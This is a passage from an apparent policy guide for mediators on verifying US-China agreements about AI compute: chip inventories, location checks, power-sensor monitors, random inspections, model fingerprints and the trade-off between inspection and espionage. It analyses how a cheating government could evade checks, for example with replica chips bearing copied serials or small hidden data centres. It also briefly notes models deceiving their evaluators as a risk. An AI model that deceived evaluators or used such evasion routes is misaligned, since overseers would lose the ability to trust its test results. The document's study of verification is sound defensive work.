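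*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification similarly. A country declares its data centres and what they do. The other side has to confirm that the declared work is real and follows the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared ones. A government that wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If inspectors would catch a false log 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, a careful cheat would hide a data centre and have about a 20% chance of being caught.

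Baker and his co-authors describe six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own, so an agreement that used several could still be verified if one failed. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspections, interviews and whistleblowing are forms of oversight. Re-running a sample of the computing work comes closest to proof, and chip features, recording devices and sensors are infrastructure. For a mediator, the practical difference is what the parties must supply: permission to enter sites for oversight,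 a computer that both sides trust for proof, and years of engineering for infrastructure.

### Where the chips are

The simplest tool is an inventory in which each country lists its data centres with the number, type and serial numbers of their chips, and inspectors add new chips as they leave the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and many small sites may be able to train one model together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries as feasible in the near term. Analysts can already use customs data to identify countries that smuggled chips pass through.

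Compiling the first list of chips is harder than keeping it up to date. *How to Catch a GPU* cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular data centres, but it looked only for large ones. A more thorough search would find many of the missing owners and might leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Governments know more than public researchers, but mostly about their own territory.

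Satellite pictures can help find large AI data centres without anyone's permission. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so these sites need conspicuous cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that this method works down to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw roughly 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed every site below. The test included only four of the smaller sites, so the exact cut-off is uncertain.

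Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres if the utility cooperates. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and 100 chips use about as much power as millions of ordinary businesses each do. The American rule on rented computing applies above about 750 chips, so neither satellites nor power records would reliably reveal a data centre just over that limit.

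In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten checks that the American authorities could introduce within about a year. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive and expensive. The inspector gets the inventory beforehand, chooses machines at random, reads their serial numbers and confirms that they work. The last step matters because serial numbers can be copied onto fakes. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas that bore the serial numbers of the missing machines. To guard against this, an inspector can have a running chip produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed report that only the genuine chip should be able to produce.

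Live video tours are cheaper but easier to fake, so Avellar and Grunewald rate them only as moderately effective. They rate random returns higher, though nobody yet uses these for export controls. The inspecting office names a chip by its serial number, and the owner has to send it in within a day or two. A supercomputing centre in the United States already replaces about 0.45% of its chips each year because of faults, so removing a few more should not disrupt a data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners deliver the chips to an American embassy. China would be very unlikely to accept that, so an agreement would need a neutral office instead.

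A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner doesn't have to let anyone into the building. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have shown a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

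The method works only for chips that are installed and connected, so it can't locate chips in transit. Scher and Thiergart also point out that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and they doubt that current chips are secure enough against a determined government. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective but say their ratings are judgments rather than test results. Huawei's chips would need a similar system, and the Chinese government would want a say in who ran the servers.

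Inspections and the methods described after them cover only chips that somebody has declared or sold legally. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the late 1980s but failed to detect its secret weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency later began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole. An AI inspectorate could do the same by comparing the inventory with chip production, imports and electricity use.

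### Whether a training run exceeded the limit

To estimate how much computing a site has done, inspectors multiply the number of chips by their top speed, their utilisation (the share of that speed they reach in practice) and the time in seconds. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H200. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform

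10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The site would pass 10²⁵ operations after 29 days.

The same formula gives the size of the hidden site a cheater would need. Finishing a run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days takes about 320 of these chips, while a run of 10²⁵ takes 3,200 and one of 10²⁷ takes 320,000. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals to ban training above limits that span this range. Satellite pictures would probably reveal a site with 320,000 chips, but almost certainly not one with 320. A mediator therefore has a reason to set the limit high, even if safety researchers would prefer a lower one.

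The operator of a declared site keeps a log of what the chips did. To check the limit, inspectors try to confirm enough of the log that the unconfirmed chip-hours could not have produced a forbidden run. In the example, 10²⁵ operations would take up about a third of the site's capacity over 90 days, so the inspectors would have to account for more than two thirds of that capacity.

Power sensors can help check compliance, because training and inference (running a finished model) draw current in different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current with a coil that sits outside the chip. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current drawn during permitted work, in this case idling and inference, and the model raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short recording segments that contained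 forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically raising the alarm within three seconds.

This result is better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought it would probably be difficult to classify work by power consumption if a government tried to fool the sensors. But it comes from a small laboratory set-up. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is too little data to estimate a rate. At that rate, though, 10,000 chips with a monitor each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, and inspectors would have to ignore all but persistent ones. The monitor can also fail without warning if the operator trains a model during the reference recording, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording.

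Network taps are devices on the cables between chips that copy the data passing through. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, which a tap records. Each government would suspect a device built by the other, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design that does not rely on a processor both sides trust. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a draft scheme by the researcher Cankaya that also assumes complete distrust.

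The recordings are most useful if inspectors can re-run some of the work. The operator saves the state of the model at intervals, along with the data and code. The inspectors choose a few intervals at random, repeat the calculations and compare the results with the operator's. Small differences are normal, because chips do not always round numbers in the same order. If the results otherwise match, the chips did the declared work. But this requires the operator to hand over a company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would have to re-run the work on a separate computer that both governments had inspected and sealed, and that reported only whether the results matched.

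No such computer is in operation between the United States and China. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two early projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing operates a test bed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its successes and failures. Both companies would profit from demand for verification, but the public attacks make the test bed's results more credible than a demonstration would be.

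Scher and Thiergart also suggest making large training runs impractical instead of monitoring for them. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions, but they could not exchange updates fast enough to train a large model efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the code. This might suit a pause on training better than a limit on it, because it would also obstruct permitted training.

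### How many random checks are enough

Inspectors can detect misreporting without checking every rack. Suppose that 2% of a country's racks are doing something other than what their operators reported. A random check has a 98% chance of landing on an accurately reported rack, and the chance that 150 checks all do so is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors would therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported rack. The total number of racks hardly matters if it is large, so 150 checks work about as well for 100,000 racks as for 10,000. If only 0.2% of racks were misreported, however, inspectors would need about 1,500 checks for the same confidence.

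This assumes that checking a false report always exposes it and that operators cannot predict where or when inspectors will look. If a check exposes a false report only half the time, 150 checks have a 78% chance of exposing at least one.

These numbers are encouraging for a limit on training. At the site with 10,000 chips, 2% of the capacity could perform only 6 × 10²³ operations in 90 days. To reach 10²⁵ in that time, the operator would have to misreport about a third of the racks, and eight random checks would have a 95% chance of finding one of them. A government could instead spread the run over 16 such sites and misreport 2% of the racks at each. Inspectors who drew their 150 checks from all 16 sites combined would still have a 95% chance of finding a misreported rack.

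Training across many sites is a manageable problem as long as the sites are on the inventory, but it makes small sites more important. Scher and Thiergart think that groups of about 5,000 chips might contribute to one large run, and that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centres.

### Whether a company uses the model that was tested

A company could give the institute a harmless model to test and use a different one. The usual remedy is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The code changes if the weights do. The institute records the fingerprint when it runs the tests, and inspectors later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Companies adjust their models often, so an agreement would also have to specify which changes require a new test.

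The company doesn't want to reveal its weights, and the institute doesn't want to reveal questions that the company could train the model to answer. Confidential computing is a chip feature meant to protect both. Each side loads its material in encrypted form, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved and produces a signed result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built versions or announced plans to, so the technology is not limited to American chips. However, Baker and his co-authors expect current versions to be hackable, and a foreign intelligence service would have a strong reason to try.

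The idea has support in China too. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists from both countries and elsewhere should work out how independent experts can check a model without seeing its weights or trade secrets. Dong doesn't speak for the government, but a mediator could present the argument in Beijing as one made at a Chinese university.

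People could do some of this work sooner. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators may already inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public. But no outside evaluator has a right to ongoing access during training, and the binding rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally. Amodei has proposed placing an evaluator inside each laboratory with the same access as an employee. The evaluator could examine internal models and see whether the company tested the right model.

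Even a secure test of the right model may produce a wrong result. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as still at an early stage, and China's safety guidance lists models deceiving their evaluators as a risk. A certificate can show that a model passed the agreed tests, but the governments still have to decide how much weight to give that result.

### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

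Many people, including engineers, technicians, buyers and managers, will know about a large training run. Inspectors can interview them separately and compare their answers with the logs. A whistleblower programme gives them a protected way to report a violation on their own initiative. Neither method requires new technology, and both can cover all three claims. For that reason, Baker and his co-authors consider whistleblower programmes the most ready of the six layers.

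They are less sure how well these programmes would work, because this depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are. A government can select and threaten the staff of a secret project, and a small project needs fewer staff. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its mechanisms and argues that companies' self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

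Intelligence agencies will watch the other country whatever the agreement allows, and they may be the best hope of finding a hidden data centre. But an agency will rarely show its evidence to a neutral inspectorate, so its findings may convince only its own government.

### How soon the tools could be ready

In the most quoted estimate, the 2025 Oxford paper *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, found that governments could not yet verify rules on data centres but could after five years of serious effort. The work would include installing special monitoring hardware in data centres and building a neutral data centre where both sides could run confidential checks.

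Harack and his co-authors based this conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that the agreement would have to cover secret military and intelligence work. A narrower agreement might be easier to check. However, the estimate of "a few years" counts from the start of a serious effort, and a couple of pilot projects do not yet amount to one.

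Other studies sound more or less hopeful, mostly because they ask about different things:

- Avellar and Grunewald say that their ten checks could begin within about a year. Most of these concern where chips are and who buys them. They rate no check on how people use the chips as highly effective.
- Scher and Thiergart say that most of the technical tools need years of research, but that inspectors with enough access can often take their place. They think governments could verify many agreements even at short notice if they wanted to badly enough.
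- Baker and his co-authors expect cheats to be able to get around chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. They are more hopeful about what staff could reveal in the meantime.
- *How to Catch a GPU* treats control over known chips as feasible already, because inspectors could switch off any chips they could not check. It expects the search for hidden sites to fail first.

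These positions are compatible. Two governments that let each other's inspectors into their data centres could check a high limit on training fairly soon, but if they refused, they would have to wait for the devices. David Sacks's claim that the United States "can't verify" therefore overstates the engineering difficulty, though it may be right about what either government would allow today.

Meanwhile, national AI institutes could build the technical capacity for verification together, as the Institute for Progress recommends. Scher and Thiergart similarly want work to start early on sealed monitoring processors, which sit beside an AI chip in a case that disables the chip if someone opens it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

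### Why a limit on compute gets harder to check

If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. About 360 H200s could do that in 90 days, and a government could hide that many chips in an ordinary building. A limit on training compute would have to keep falling to cover dangerous models, so inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites.

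Baker and his co-authors conclude that verification probably cannot stop a given capability from eventually spreading, but that it can monitor the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up. They add that limiting chip production would give governments more time, at a considerable cost.

Heavy use of compute after training creates a different gap, because a power sensor can't distinguish it from ordinary inference. Some training methods also have a model produce huge numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, so much of the work looks permitted. An agreement that covered such uses would need logs of everything a data centre does, including work for customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights locked inside a few closely monitored data centres. That could not work for open-weight models, which include most of the leading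 Chinese ones.

Rules on AI research would be even harder to check, since an important experiment may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check them and acknowledges that such work could also help people evade the rules. Inspectors can't avoid that risk entirely, because they shouldn't put much trust in a method until outsiders have tried to defeat it.

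### Matching each term to a check

Few compromise terms need all of these tools. A government doesn't need to check compliance if it loses nothing when the other side fails to comply, as with an exchange of testing methods. For other terms, the drafter can start with the least intrusive method that would give the other side a reason to believe a claim of compliance.

| Term | Lightest useful check | When it could start | What it could miss |
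|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and number of chips sold | Laboratory tests of samples; matching export and import records | Now | Smuggled chips |
| Chips stay at declared sites | Response-time checks, with an inspection if something looks wrong | About a year for some Nvidia chips | Chips in transit or switched off |
| Limit on rented computing | Audits of cloud companies' bills and chip-hours | About a year | Customers who split work among several companies |
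| No military buyers | Checks on the buyer's owners and line of business | Now | Well-prepared front companies |
| Mineral licences | Customs records and buyers' receipts | Now | Quiet delays |
| Notice before new trade controls | Official publication of the rules | Now | Informal instructions to companies |
| Notice of AI incidents | Protected whistleblowing | As soon as the law protects staff | Incidents that few people know about |
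| Tests before release | A signed result and the tested model's fingerprint | Soon for basic versions; later for ones secure against governments | Dangerous abilities that the tests don't reveal |
| Tests before internal use | An evaluator inside the company | As soon as governments and companies agree | Models kept from the evaluator |
| Limit on the size of training runs | A chip inventory, inspectors and random checks of logs | Soon with wide access; a few years with monitoring devices | Small hidden sites and better algorithms |
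| Ten-year pause with inference-only chips | Inspections of chip factories; cameras on switched-off training chips | Inspections soon; the new chips later | Undeclared old chips and gains from heavier use |
| Exchange of testing methods | None | Now | Methods that a government keeps to itself |

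## Agreeing how much inspection each side will accept

Governments sometimes refuse inspections that would work. An inspector who can tell whether a data centre has trained a forbidden model will usually learn other things there, such as how quickly the country could turn its chips to military use. A mediator has to look for a level of inspection that reassures one government without revealing too much about the other, and such a level may not exist.

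### Why inspections that reassure can also expose

Two rivals in an arms race could in principle agree to stay at their current relative strength and save the money, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments could end this fear by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time, but refuse because what the inspectors saw would also help the other side in a war or an arms race.

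In their model, one government might secretly arm while the other monitors it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret programme has a 20% chance of succeeding in a given year, success is worth 100 points to the government and a year's work costs 5. Cheating then gains it 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 points on average. Suppose the agreement is worth 30 points to the government. It loses those points if the programme succeeds, because it will reveal the new weapon to gain leverage, or if inspectors discover the programme first. If p is the chance that inspectors discover a programme that has not yet succeeded, the expected loss is 30 × (0.2 + 0.8p), which exceeds the 15-point gain when p is above 37.5%.

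Inspections will not deter cheating unless they are likely enough to catch it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. This requirement becomes stricter as programmes get faster. If a programme had a 30% chance of success, inspections would need about a 76% chance of catching it.

The security requirement limits inspections, which must not reveal so much that the monitoring government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If inspections would reveal that much before they had a 37.5% chance of discovering a violation, no level of inspection would work, even though both governments would be better off without the race.

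Iraq is the clearest of their cases. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams, and the office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was still hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

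American and Soviet negotiators did better with the 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but concluded that they could not accept these at their own sites. They then proposed much narrower inspections, in which a sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A mediator should therefore ask exactly what inspectors would expose, since officials may cite national security when they fear embarrassment.

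### Where AI data centres fall

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, and it affects how much inspection an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it affects how much else inspectors would see. Their comparison of 24 weapons technologies gives four groups:

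| | Few uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Missiles in silos: governments agreed on limits fairly easily | Warships: governments relied on spying or restricted visits |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel: governments accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber and space weapons: governments agreed on almost nothing |

How easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart can change over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and spacecraft used the same boosters and launch sites. A decade later, the missiles stood in underground silos that looked nothing like a civilian launch centre, and American negotiators stopped demanding inspections to tell them apart.

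For AI data centres, distinguishability is low because an outsider can't see what the chips are doing. Integration is high because, as Daley notes, the same cluster may serve researchers, customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. This puts AI in the worst group, and Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. They think governments would have more success with rules on behaviour such as attacks than with limits on what each may possess, but under such rules a government can respond only after the damage is done.

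However, an agreement can cover only part of AI. Inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips do, and power sensors may make training easier to distinguish from other work. Both governments could also reduce integration by confining the largest training runs to designated sites with no military or intelligence customers, where inspectors would see fewer secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar choice in the 2015 deal with Iran, which covered reactors and centrifuge plants closely but left out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement like this would leave inspectors knowing less about the excluded sites.

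### The chip example with inspectors

In the second version of the invented chip example, the seller would supply at most 250,000 chips a year and the buyer would accept no fewer than 300,000. Suppose neutral inspectors could carry out either a light inspection, reading serial numbers at a random sample of declared sites, or an intrusive one, in which they also read logs of what the chips did and interview staff.

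| Inspection | Seller's maximum | Buyer's minimum | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250,000 | 300,000 | None |
| Light | 380,000 | 330,000 | 330,000 to 380,000 |
| Intrusive | 420,000 | 450,000 | None |

If there are no inspectors, the seller assumes that many of the chips will end up with the buyer's army. Light inspection would reveal most large diversions, so the seller is willing to supply 130,000 more chips. The buyer would have to disclose where its chips are, and wants 30,000 more in return.

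Intrusive inspection adds less for the seller, who already knows where most of the chips are, so the maximum it would sell rises by only another 40,000 chips. But the buyer's rivals could learn from the logs how its best companies train their models and which data centres serve its government. The buyer wants another 120,000 chips in return, which leaves no number that both sides would accept. Real governments might refuse to reveal such secrets for any number of chips.

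The number of chips and the inspection rules therefore belong in the same proposal. Without inspectors, an offer of 350,000 chips is too high for the seller. Under light inspection it is acceptable to both governments, and under intrusive inspection it is too low for the buyer. A mediator can ask each government privately how many chips it would accept under each of several inspection schemes. This avoids a quarrel like the one in 1963 over whether to settle the number or the rules first. But under light inspection, the range acceptable to both governments is only 50,000 chips wide, so even modest bluffing could hide it.

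### Who decides what is adequate

The seller's maximum also depends on how much undetected diversion it will tolerate, and engineers cannot decide that for it. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that how much verification an arms agreement needs depends on political beliefs, including beliefs about the other side's intentions.

American standards for verifying arms control have varied accordingly. In the first decade of the Cold War, officials demanded something close to "foolproof" verification. In the 1960s, Schelling, Morton Halperin and their colleagues argued that verification was "adequate" if it could deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to prevent harm. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, a much stricter standard, because its officials believed that even low-level cheating could help the Soviet Union. They held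 this view even though satellites had greatly improved American monitoring by then.

Some officials also set high standards to prevent agreement. Gallagher writes that opponents of arms control in the Reagan administration demanded on-site inspections because they were confident Moscow would refuse. In *The politics of verification* (1993), Van Der Vink and Paine also found that people misused technical arguments during the 1982–1990 talks on verifying two limits on nuclear tests. The same talks produced new inspection procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance, so the technical work served more than political purposes.

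Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They think hawks can block agreements only because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would expose too much. The 1987 missile treaty partly supports both accounts. The redesigned inspections exposed less, and Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much exposure mattered.

Some people object to inspections because they are worried about secrets, and others because they oppose any agreement. A mediator can try to tell them apart by asking each objector to write down what inspections they would accept. Someone worried about secrets can usually answer, and the mediator can then redesign the inspections, but someone who opposes any agreement will probably find a new objection to each design.

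### How better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement

Daley argued in August 2026 that the espionage problem and the adequacy problem make each other worse. A government that fears what inspectors could infer will restrict the data they can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of espionage.

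AI could speed up this cycle. Software that finds a hidden training run in power and network records may also reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's shortage of chips. The inspected government also has to consider what future systems could extract from stored records. In the chip example, better analysis software could raise the buyer's minimum even if inspectors collected the same data.

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, likewise judged that using AI as a monitoring tool would make arms agreements less likely, but that small satellites would make them more likely. Satellites don't need the other government's permission to take pictures, so using those pictures to check an agreement reveals nothing new. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making the American–Soviet missile limits of 1972 possible, after a proposed freeze failed in 1964.

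Daley's argument is therefore strongest for monitoring that needs the other side's cooperation. A government reveals little by declaring a large data centre that satellites can already see, but handing over the logs could reveal a great deal. No such agreement exists for AI, so nobody has measured how strong the cycle would be.

### Checks that reveal only compliance

Some researchers hope to avoid the trade-off with zero-knowledge methods. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines these as checks that confirm a claim about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data. A data centre's operator might prove that no training run had exceeded a limit while keeping its code, customers and models secret. Nuclear researchers have worked on similar ways to confirm that two warheads are the same without revealing their design.

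If such a check gave the chip seller as much assurance as intrusive inspection and burdened the buyer no more than light inspection, the range would run from 330,000 to 420,000 chips. The research could therefore be worth a lot to both governments.

But the buyer would have to believe that the device revealed nothing else. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. A host can decide where a human inspector goes, but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or remembering what was there. With a fixed camera, both sides can agree in advance what it will see. The makers of a more complicated device may have to disclose how it works to show that it is equally limited, and this could reveal their own secrets. Old, well-understood equipment may therefore be easier to accept than the best available.

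Daley points out that even a device that reports only "yes" or "no" might reveal, over a series of reports, how often a laboratory runs experiments. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley does not think this proves that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile government. Some of the evidence inspectors need is also secret in itself. For example, they need a list of data centres to check a limit on training, but in a war that list would show an enemy what to bomb.

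If these methods worked, they would weaken the start of Daley's cycle, because a government with less to fear would have less reason to restrict data. Opponents could still demand a higher standard. For example, a proof about declared data centres cannot rule out an undeclared one, so someone would still have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

### Who would run the inspections

Daley suggests a technical secretariat that the parties govern jointly. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request access if they did not match. Each government would have to trust that the other's staff were not passing on what they learned. The secretariat could also deadlock, because a government accused of a violation would help run it. The mediator could propose a technical director from a third country who could request more data without a vote,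 but both governments would then have to trust that person's judgment.

Inspectors from third states could go further. Coe and Vaynman note that an outside body would in principle remove the trade-off if it reported only whether a country was complying. The monitoring government would have to trust this body to report violations, and the inspected government would have to trust that no foreign agency had penetrated it, which is a lot to ask after Iraq. The inspectors' home countries, like a mediator's, could also come under pressure. A mediator could let each government reject individual inspectors, and could require inspectors from different countries to visit sites together.

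The International Atomic Energy Agency is the obvious model for inspection, partly because it keeps governments' declarations confidential. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. It rates confidential hardware lists as having low feasibility for now, because no central body has the power to require them. It rates a database of public information as highly feasible, since researchers could build it without any government's consent. Both governments would have to trust the database's editors, but they could check the entries against the original sources.

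### Agreeing on errors in advance

Shared test exercises probably require the least trust. One team of engineers tries to hide a training run and another tries to find it. The seismologists in Geneva tested their system in much the same way before there was a treaty. Daley recommends short rounds with agreed assumptions about the cheater, disclosed funding, and independent repetition. Each government can repeat a test on its own chips, so it doesn't have to take the other's word for the result. It can't know, however, whether the other is holding back its best way to cheat.

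Gallagher's dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), concludes that the superpowers' adversarial approach to verification increased the pressure to spy and cheat. It recommends making more decisions about verification jointly.

The exercises would show how often checks go wrong, and the governments could then agree on which error rates to accept. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of honestly reported racks and catches 90% of misreported ones. If inspectors made 150 random checks in a country that had misreported nothing, they would still have about a 78% chance of flagging at least one rack, which the country's rival might well announce as a violation.

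Suppose inspectors repeat the check on each flagged rack and count only racks that fail twice. The honest country's risk falls to about 1.5%. If a country has misreported 2% of its racks, the chance of catching at least one falls only from 93% to 91%. This assumes that errors in the two checks are independent, which they would not be if the same kind of log caused both.

Whether 91% is adequate is still a political choice. A 1985 study by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found no general answer to how much verification is enough and concluded that governments must negotiate the level for each agreement. If two governments settle on a standard before the first inspection, neither can raise it later just because it dislikes a result. Both would have to trust the measured error rates, and independent laboratories could help by repeating the tests. The same standard should apply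 to both countries, so that a government demanding near certainty also has to accept the inspections needed to provide it on its own territory.

### Stored data and ambiguous findings

Rules on data retention could reduce the risk that future AI systems will extract secrets from old records. For example, inspectors might delete raw records after 90 days and keep only their conclusions. However, the inspected government would have to trust the inspectors to delete every copy, and the inspectors would lose evidence they might need if a whistleblower came forward a year later.

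The records may be better left in the inspected country, in a store that opens only with keys from both governments. The inspected government would then have to trust that the lock would not open without its key, and its rival would have to trust that nobody had altered the records before they were stored. Daley adds that the inspected government should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

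Some findings will remain unclear. Gallagher recalls that Schelling and Halperin saw compliance less as law enforcement than as continuing to negotiate what the rules meant, whether a party had broken them and how to fix the problem. An AI agreement could set out steps for handling unclear findings: a written question, a reply within three days, a visit within a week and then a ruling from an expert panel, which could find compliance, a violation or neither.

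The steps have to be quick, because the 10,000-chip site in the earlier calculation could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. A month-long procedure might not end until after the model had been trained. A government should also be able to keep inspectors out of a particular room and offer other evidence instead, since Iraq's refusals turned out to be a poor indicator of whether it had weapons.

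Both governments would have to trust the panel, and each would have to trust the other not to treat an unclear finding as proof of guilt. SIPRI observed that governments tend to use evidence to reinforce what they already think, so this will be difficult. The first consequence of an unclear finding should therefore be small, such as extra inspections. Daley suggests reserving stronger measures, such as suspending access to each other's markets, for later.

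### If one side thinks a lead is decisive

Inspections can help two governments that do not trust each other, but only if both already want a limit. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce it. Daley's proposal requires only that countries declare and monitor large training runs, but even that assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leading country that did expect this would lose by declaring its runs, because doing so would warn its rival.

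Coe and Vaynman's model, which might seem to contradict this, fits AI development badly. It implies that two rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. Neither side would be militarily worse off than without the deal, and both would save the cost of the race. But larger AI models can earn money and help scientists as well as soldiers, so stopping would also mean giving up civilian benefits. A leader that expected to win outright would also want compensation for giving up that win, and its rival might have nothing of comparable value to offer.

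In the chip example, a seller who believed that selling any advanced chip could make it lose a decisive lead would have a maximum close to zero, and inspections would barely raise that maximum. Before spending months on inspection rules, a mediator can ask each government privately whether it would sign if it were certain that the other was complying. If either says no, better inspections will not produce an agreement now, though the engineers' work may still be useful after a serious incident.

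## Handling refusal and judging whether a proposal had influence

Two governments may refuse a draft even after the mediator has worked out the terms and inspections. The mediator's next step should depend on why they refused. Later, the mediator and its funders will want to know whether the draft changed anything. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a good case to practise on, because experts from both countries had published a similar idea about two weeks earlier.

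### What to do after a refusal

Revising the draft makes sense if the objections concern particular clauses and both governments still want an agreement. With the chip term sheet, for example, Beijing might object only to naming the companies that use chips remotely. The mediator could ask for categories of users instead and leave the other seven rows alone. It should send both governments the new version with a list of changes, since an unexplained change can look like a favour to the other side.

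If one part of a package blocks agreement on the rest, the mediator can split it. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, several Chinese experts rejected American companies' calls to slow AI down, but one of them, Gong Ke, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. If Chinese officials think the same way, they would refuse a text that combines a slowdown with incident reports, but might accept the reports alone. Before splitting a package, the mediator should ask each government whether it would sign each part separately, because a government may be willing to accept one part only in exchange for the other.

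Technical groups can help when governments disagree about a fact or a definition, such as what counts as an AI incident. The mediator should give each group one question and a deadline. Otherwise a government that dislikes the whole proposal can send it to the experts and leave it there.

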